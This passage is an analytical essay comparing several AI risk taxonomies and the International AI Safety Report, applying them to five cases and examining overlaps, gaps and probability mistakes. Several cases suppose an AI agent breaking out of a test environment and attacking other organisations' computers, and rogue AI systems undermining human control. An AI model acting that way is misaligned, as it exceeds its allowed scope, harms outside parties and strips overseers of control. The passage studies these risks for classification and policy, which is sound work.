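| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

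If every answer is yes, the harm is type 6, state weaponisation. One of their stories illustrates type 1. Employers use a free algorithm to predict which job applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more of these people, and the algorithm then rates them as even more likely to be arrested. The harm is type 1 because many people contributed to it and no single group is responsible.

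*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into four categories by their source. Malicious use covers intentional harm, and the AI race covers competitive pressure on companies and armies. Organisational risks are accidents in the complex organisations that build and run AI. Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control, for example because they pursue a flawed goal. The paper addresses a wide audience and supports its categories with historical disasters and invented stories.

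Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected existing classifications of AI risk by searching academic databases, asking experts for suggestions and following citations. By March 2025 their database, which they run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contained 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies. They found that one scheme could not fit both broad categories such as "diffusion of responsibility" and narrow ones such as "noisy training data", so they made two. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven subject areas, divided into 24 subdomains. They coded each risk as its source presented it.

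Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) based *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* on a review of academic writing about large-scale harm from AI. Three reviewers screened 1,452 unique documents from three databases and kept 86. From a rapid reading of these, they listed 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources, meaning causes or contributing factors. They adopted the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk but took it to mean large-scale risks to society, so in practice their list covers risks that are systemic by scale. They did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible.

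The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The 2025 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) keeps these three categories but changes what the systemic one contains. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to review the drafts, so the categories had to be acceptable to readers with very different concerns.

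### Five cases

None of these authors classified exactly the following cases, so the table applies their definitions and their nearest examples.

- **Pathogen:** a terrorist uses a company's general-purpose AI model to design a pathogen and releases it.
- **Agent:** a developer tells an AI agent to stay inside a test environment, but it breaks out and attacks other organisations' computers.
- **Trading:** banks use trading models from several suppliers, the models all sell the same shares at once, and prices crash.
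- **Jobs:** employers hire fewer beginners because AI can do much of their work.
- **Power:** one company gets so far ahead in AI that businesses and governments have to accept its terms.

| Taxonomy | Pathogen | Agent | Trading | Jobs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Type 3, 4 or 5 | Type 3 or 4 | Type 1 | Type 1 | Type 1 or 4 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AI | AI race, by analogy | AI race | Malicious use |
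| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human, intentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional | Human, intent unclear | Human, intent unclear |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Weapons and mass harm | AI pursuing its own goals | Multi-agent risks | Inequality and job quality | Power centralisation |
| Uuk and colleagues | Warfare or security | Control | Economy | Economy | Power |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Malicious use | Malfunction | Systemic | Systemic | Systemic, in part |
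| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious use | Malfunction | Divided between chapters | Systemic | No chapter of its own |
| EU Code of Practice | Specified systemic risk | Specified systemic risk | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Nearly everyone classifies the pathogen case as deliberate harm. Critch and Russell are the exception because their later questions are about the AI's creators, not its users. The company did not intend to harm anyone. If it thought its safeguards had made the risk small, the case is type 3. If it expected a substantial risk and released the model anyway, the case is type 4, wilful indifference, which is a harsh label for a company that took precautions. Yet their discussion of type 5, criminal weaponisation, includes criminals who repurpose somebody else's AI, such as software for delivery drones, and by that discussion the case is type 5.

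Hendrycks and colleagues' bioterrorism story also fits two of their categories. In it, a biotechnology company gives approved researchers access to its model, the model leaks, and an extremist group uses it to make a virus. The attack is malicious use, but the leak is an organisational failure, and better security might have prevented the attack even if no one had identified the extremists.

### Loss of control: systemic risk or malfunction?

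The taxonomies disagree most sharply about the word "systemic" in the agent case. The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control as a specified systemic risk, but both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* classify it as a malfunction. Both editions also put biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, so none of the EU's four specified systemic risks appears in either edition's systemic chapter.

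EU law and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* define systemic risk in nearly opposite ways. EU law calls a risk systemic when it comes from what the most advanced models can do. The report uses the word for risks that go beyond the capabilities of individual models and come from their widespread use. Bengio and colleagues define it in much the same way as the report and warn that the EU AI Act uses the term differently.

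Most of this disagreement is about words. An expert could accept every factual claim in the 2026 chapter on loss of control and still agree that EU law should make developers test for it. But under the EU AI Act, a risk's label determines what a developer must assess, while in the *International AI Safety Report* it only determines which chapter covers the risk.

"Malfunction" is also an awkward name for what that chapter describes. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for losing control: an AI system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The harmful tendency might arise by accident in training, or somebody might deliberately tell a system to escape human control, which would be malicious use. Competition might lead a company to give its agents too much access or to spend too little on safeguards, which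 is a structural cause.

Bengio and colleagues also limit the chapter to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control. In *passive* loss of control, people come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer direct events. The systemic chapter covers part of this under human autonomy. This scheme therefore separates Christiano's "bang" from his "whimper", and someone who read only one of the chapters would miss the connection between them.

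Classification also depends on the severity of the incident. For Bengio and colleagues, control is lost only if regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. An agent that attacks other companies for an afternoon before its developer shuts it down would belong in their chapter on reliability. The EU's Code covers the risk that people will lose control, so a developer would have to treat the same incident as evidence about a specified systemic risk, even though people regained control.

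### From six systemic risks to two

The systemic part of the *International AI Safety Report* changed considerably in a year.

| Systemic risk in the 2025 edition | Place in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Labour markets | Still a systemic risk |
| Global divide in AI research | No chapter of its own |
| Concentrated markets and single points of failure | Single points of failure became a challenge for risk management |
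| Environment | Outside the new scope |
| Privacy | Outside the new scope |
| Copyright | Outside the new scope |

The 2026 edition's other systemic risk is human autonomy, which has its own chapter for the first time. The chapter covers how AI affects people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. It cites a study in which doctors' tumour detection rate without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of using AI to help find tumours. It also discusses AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on people's social lives.

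Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation. They now concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because they think careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest. They also wanted to complement other bodies that study AI's broader effects, such as the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. That panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) has sections on environmental effects and human rights, so it covers some of the subjects they left out.

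This explanation works well for copyright and privacy, but less well for concentrated markets. Bengio and colleagues list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the narrower scope leaves out, but they don't list market concentration. They still discuss single points of failure at some length, in a chapter on why AI risks are hard to manage. They explain that no regulator can easily see all the uses of a popular model, and that repairing it after release disrupts the people who rely on it.

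There is a reasonable case for the move, though Bengio and colleagues do not make it explicitly. Dependence on a few models does no harm until something else goes wrong, such as a faulty update or an attack. It then makes the harm larger, so it resembles thin capital at a bank more than a bank failure. Uuk and colleagues similarly list algorithmic monoculture and dependence on a few providers among their 50 sources of risk, not their 13 risks.

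Financial authorities still use "systemic risk" in its older sense. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to Britain's financial system, identified concentration among suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a channel for systemic risk. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* places the same vulnerability outside its chapter on systemic risks, which covers jobs and chatbot companions.

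### Trading, power and the number of models

These moves weaken the classification of the trading case most. The series' *Interim Report* (2024) had warned that banks relying on one model might inadvertently make similar choices and destabilise markets. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues mention correlated failures among AI agents in their chapter on malfunctions, noting that evidence is limited. They cover shared models under risk management. Neither placement quite fits a crash caused jointly by models that work as intended.

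Two other taxonomies also use the flash crash of 2010, but for different purposes. Critch and Russell give it as an example of type 1, because algorithms from many companies interacted and nobody was primarily responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate category for financial crashes, and use the event as an analogy when discussing the military AI race. If several countries automated their defences, one false alarm could set off a "flash war" of attacks and counter-attacks before people could intervene. Unlike a fall in the share market, which can be reversed within hours, a missile strike cannot be undone.

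The answer also depends on how many suppliers there are. If every bank used one company's model, the answer to Critch and Russell's first question would change, because one group would have created the technology. The crash might then be type 3 (worse than expected). Hacker and colleagues explicitly separate the failure of a single widely used model from correlated failures of several models. They add two levels, at which companies build a model into a large platform or institutions build it into high-stakes work such as finance or policing. This scheme does little to identify who is to blame, but a regulator can use it to tell whether adding a second supplier would help.

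The taxonomies disagree about whether concentrated power requires anyone to misbehave. Hendrycks and colleagues classify it as malicious use because they have in mind governments and companies that use AI to entrench themselves, for example through surveillance and propaganda. But a company could also become dominant because few rivals can afford to compete. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Uuk and colleagues list concentrated power as a risk and "winner-take-all dynamics" as one of its possible sources, which allows for dominance without malice. In Critch and Russell's scheme, a company that knowingly harms society in pursuit of profit is type 4, whereas a market that drifts towards one winner is closer to type 1.

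Putting pathogens and concentrated power in the same category has a practical drawback, because a measure against one can worsen the other. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous models to keep terrorists from using them, but they acknowledge that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could help that minority hold on to power.

### Fewer entry-level jobs

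All the general taxonomies can include job losses, but they explain them differently. Hendrycks and colleagues blame competition, since a company that keeps its human workers may lose to one that replaces them. Uuk and colleagues put job losses in their economy category and identify AI's ability to automate jobs as the source. Critch and Russell have stories about unemployment in two of their types. In Critch's production web, which they retell as a type 1 story, automation eliminates nearly all jobs. In a type 2 story, a chatbot becomes far more popular than its creators expected and advises so many young adults to get away from their sources of stress that whole groups of friends quit their jobs.

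The evidence that AI is already reducing entry-level work is mixed. Bengio and colleagues, covering research published before December 2025, report that studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and total employment. Other research found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment had fallen among early-career workers since late 2022 but held steady or grown among older workers. In Britain, the firms most exposed to AI slowed hiring, particularly of junior staff. Demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply after the release of ChatGPT, but demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent.

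These findings are compatible, because beginners in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and can lose work without visibly changing total employment. But most of the studies measure exposure, which is whether AI could do a job's tasks, not whether employers used it. Employers might also have hired fewer beginners because interest rates were high or because they had hired too many people earlier.

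If AI leads firms to train fewer beginners, the harm may be systemic in how it arises before it is large enough to be systemic in scale. A firm that pays to train a beginner can lose the trained worker to a rival. Beginners used to offset some of the training cost by doing routine tasks. Once AI does those tasks, each firm has more reason to leave training to others, and all of them could later run short of experienced staff. The EU's list does not include this harm, and its legal definition of systemic risk would be hard to meet if cheaper, older models could do the same routine tasks.

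### Overlaps, gaps and mixed causes

Ideally, a taxonomy's categories cover every case, separate causes from outcomes and do not overlap, but none of these taxonomies meets all three criteria.

Critch and Russell come closest to covering every case without overlap. Each of their questions has a yes-or-no answer, so every harm to society falls into exactly one type if people agree on the answers. They may not, because "primarily accountable" and "substantial risk" are matters of judgement. Critch and Russell also point out that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their type 1 is deliberately a catch-all, and it includes a brief market crash, discrimination in hiring and the possible extinction of humanity.

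The causal taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues covers every risk by including "other" as an option. They classified the intent behind 31 percent of the risks as "other", often because the source had not made the intent clear. They also use "intentional" in an unusual sense, for any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An agent that breaks out of a test to get a better score therefore counts as acting intentionally, whether or not it has anything like a human intention.

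Their domain taxonomy has overlaps. The pathogen fits the subdomain for weapons and mass harm, but the subdomain for AI with dangerous capabilities also includes help with developing weapons. Most taxonomies in the database have large gaps. On average, a document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned more than 19. Bengio and colleagues say that their three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

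Uuk and colleagues make the clearest attempt to separate causes from outcomes, by listing them in different tables, but some items could go in either. Their risks include governance failures, and their sources include AI development that outpaces regulation, which is one way for governance to fail. They also list arms races under the security risk and "dangerous development races" as a source. "Irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts, which is neither a cause nor an outcome, and a loss of democracy or a concentration of power could also be irreversible.

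Mixing is more serious in the *International AI Safety Report* because its categories are based on different criteria. Malicious use and malfunction describe how a harm begins, while systemic risk describes how widely people use the technology. If a faulty model gave millions of people the same bad medical advice, the harm would begin with a malfunction and become large through widespread use. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting risks only by source, but they must then assign each outcome to one main source, even if it has several.

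### When overlap matters

The best defence of overlapping categories is that these lists are mainly checklists. A developer who considers a pathogen attack under both "misuse" and "dangerous capabilities" spends a little extra time. Strict boundaries could lead each team to assume that another was handling the attack, so that nobody considered it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they aim to ask what could go wrong before it does, and overlap hardly hinders that. It may even help, because a security expert and an economist can notice different things about the same event.

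Problems begin when people use a checklist for arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 percent chance to a catastrophe from an AI race and a 5 percent chance to one from a rogue AI. If 3 percentage points of each refer to the same event, in which a rushed company releases an agent that it cannot control, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

4% + 5% − 3% = 6%

Adding the two categories would give 9 percent, which is 50 percent higher. Addition is correct only for outcomes that cannot happen together. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of their catastrophes are mutually exclusive, but others clearly can happen together.

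The word "independent" can cause a similar mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking), partly on the premise that there are several independent catastrophic risks, including the misuse of an obedient system and the slow accumulation of harm. This is a good reply to the view that making AI obedient would remove the danger, because obedience does not prevent misuse. But it does not show that the risks are statistically independent, which would mean that learning one had happened left the chances of the others unchanged. If a race makes several of them more likely, news of one catastrophe would be a reason to expect another.

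Categories can also mislead people about responsibility. Suppose a government assigns malicious use to the police, malfunctions to a product-safety regulator and systemic risks to the finance ministry. When the agent breaks out of its test, the case goes to the product regulator, who looks for a defect in the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) stresses that reliability and safety are related but different, much as Leveson and colleagues had argued about spacecraft. The agent may have done what its training rewarded, in an environment that somebody had left connected to the internet. It would then be more useful to ask who gave the agent that access and why the company was in a hurry than to look for a defect.

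Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for AI is spread among those who develop a model, build products with it, deploy it and use it. A single label tends to emphasize only one of these groups. "Malicious use" emphasizes the terrorist over the company whose model leaked. Shah complains that "structural" seems to excuse everyone, and the same could be said of "systemic". Critch and Russell take accountability most seriously, but their later questions concern only the creators, so they would largely overlook a bank that used a trading model carelessly.

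A third mistake is to treat how often a risk appears as evidence of its size. The figures from Slattery and colleagues show why this does not work.

| Subdomain | Share of the 1,612 risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |

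Toxic content has more entries in the database than weapons and mass harm, though few people would consider insults and violent images the greater danger to society. More documents mention weapons and mass harm. Multi-agent risks have roughly three times as many entries as competition between developers, but only about a quarter as many documents mention them. About three documents must have supplied nearly 50 entries on multi-agent risks. Entry counts depend on how finely an author divides a subject, since discussing it in a single paragraph adds only one entry.

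The counts also depend on how researchers search. Uuk and colleagues searched for English-language documents that combined a term for AI with a phrase such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm", so a paper on how trading algorithms copy one another would not appear unless it also used one of those phrases. They list their categories alphabetically to avoid implying a ranking. An analyst comparing the risks of a pathogen and a market crash has to estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do, rather than rely on the number of papers that mention it.
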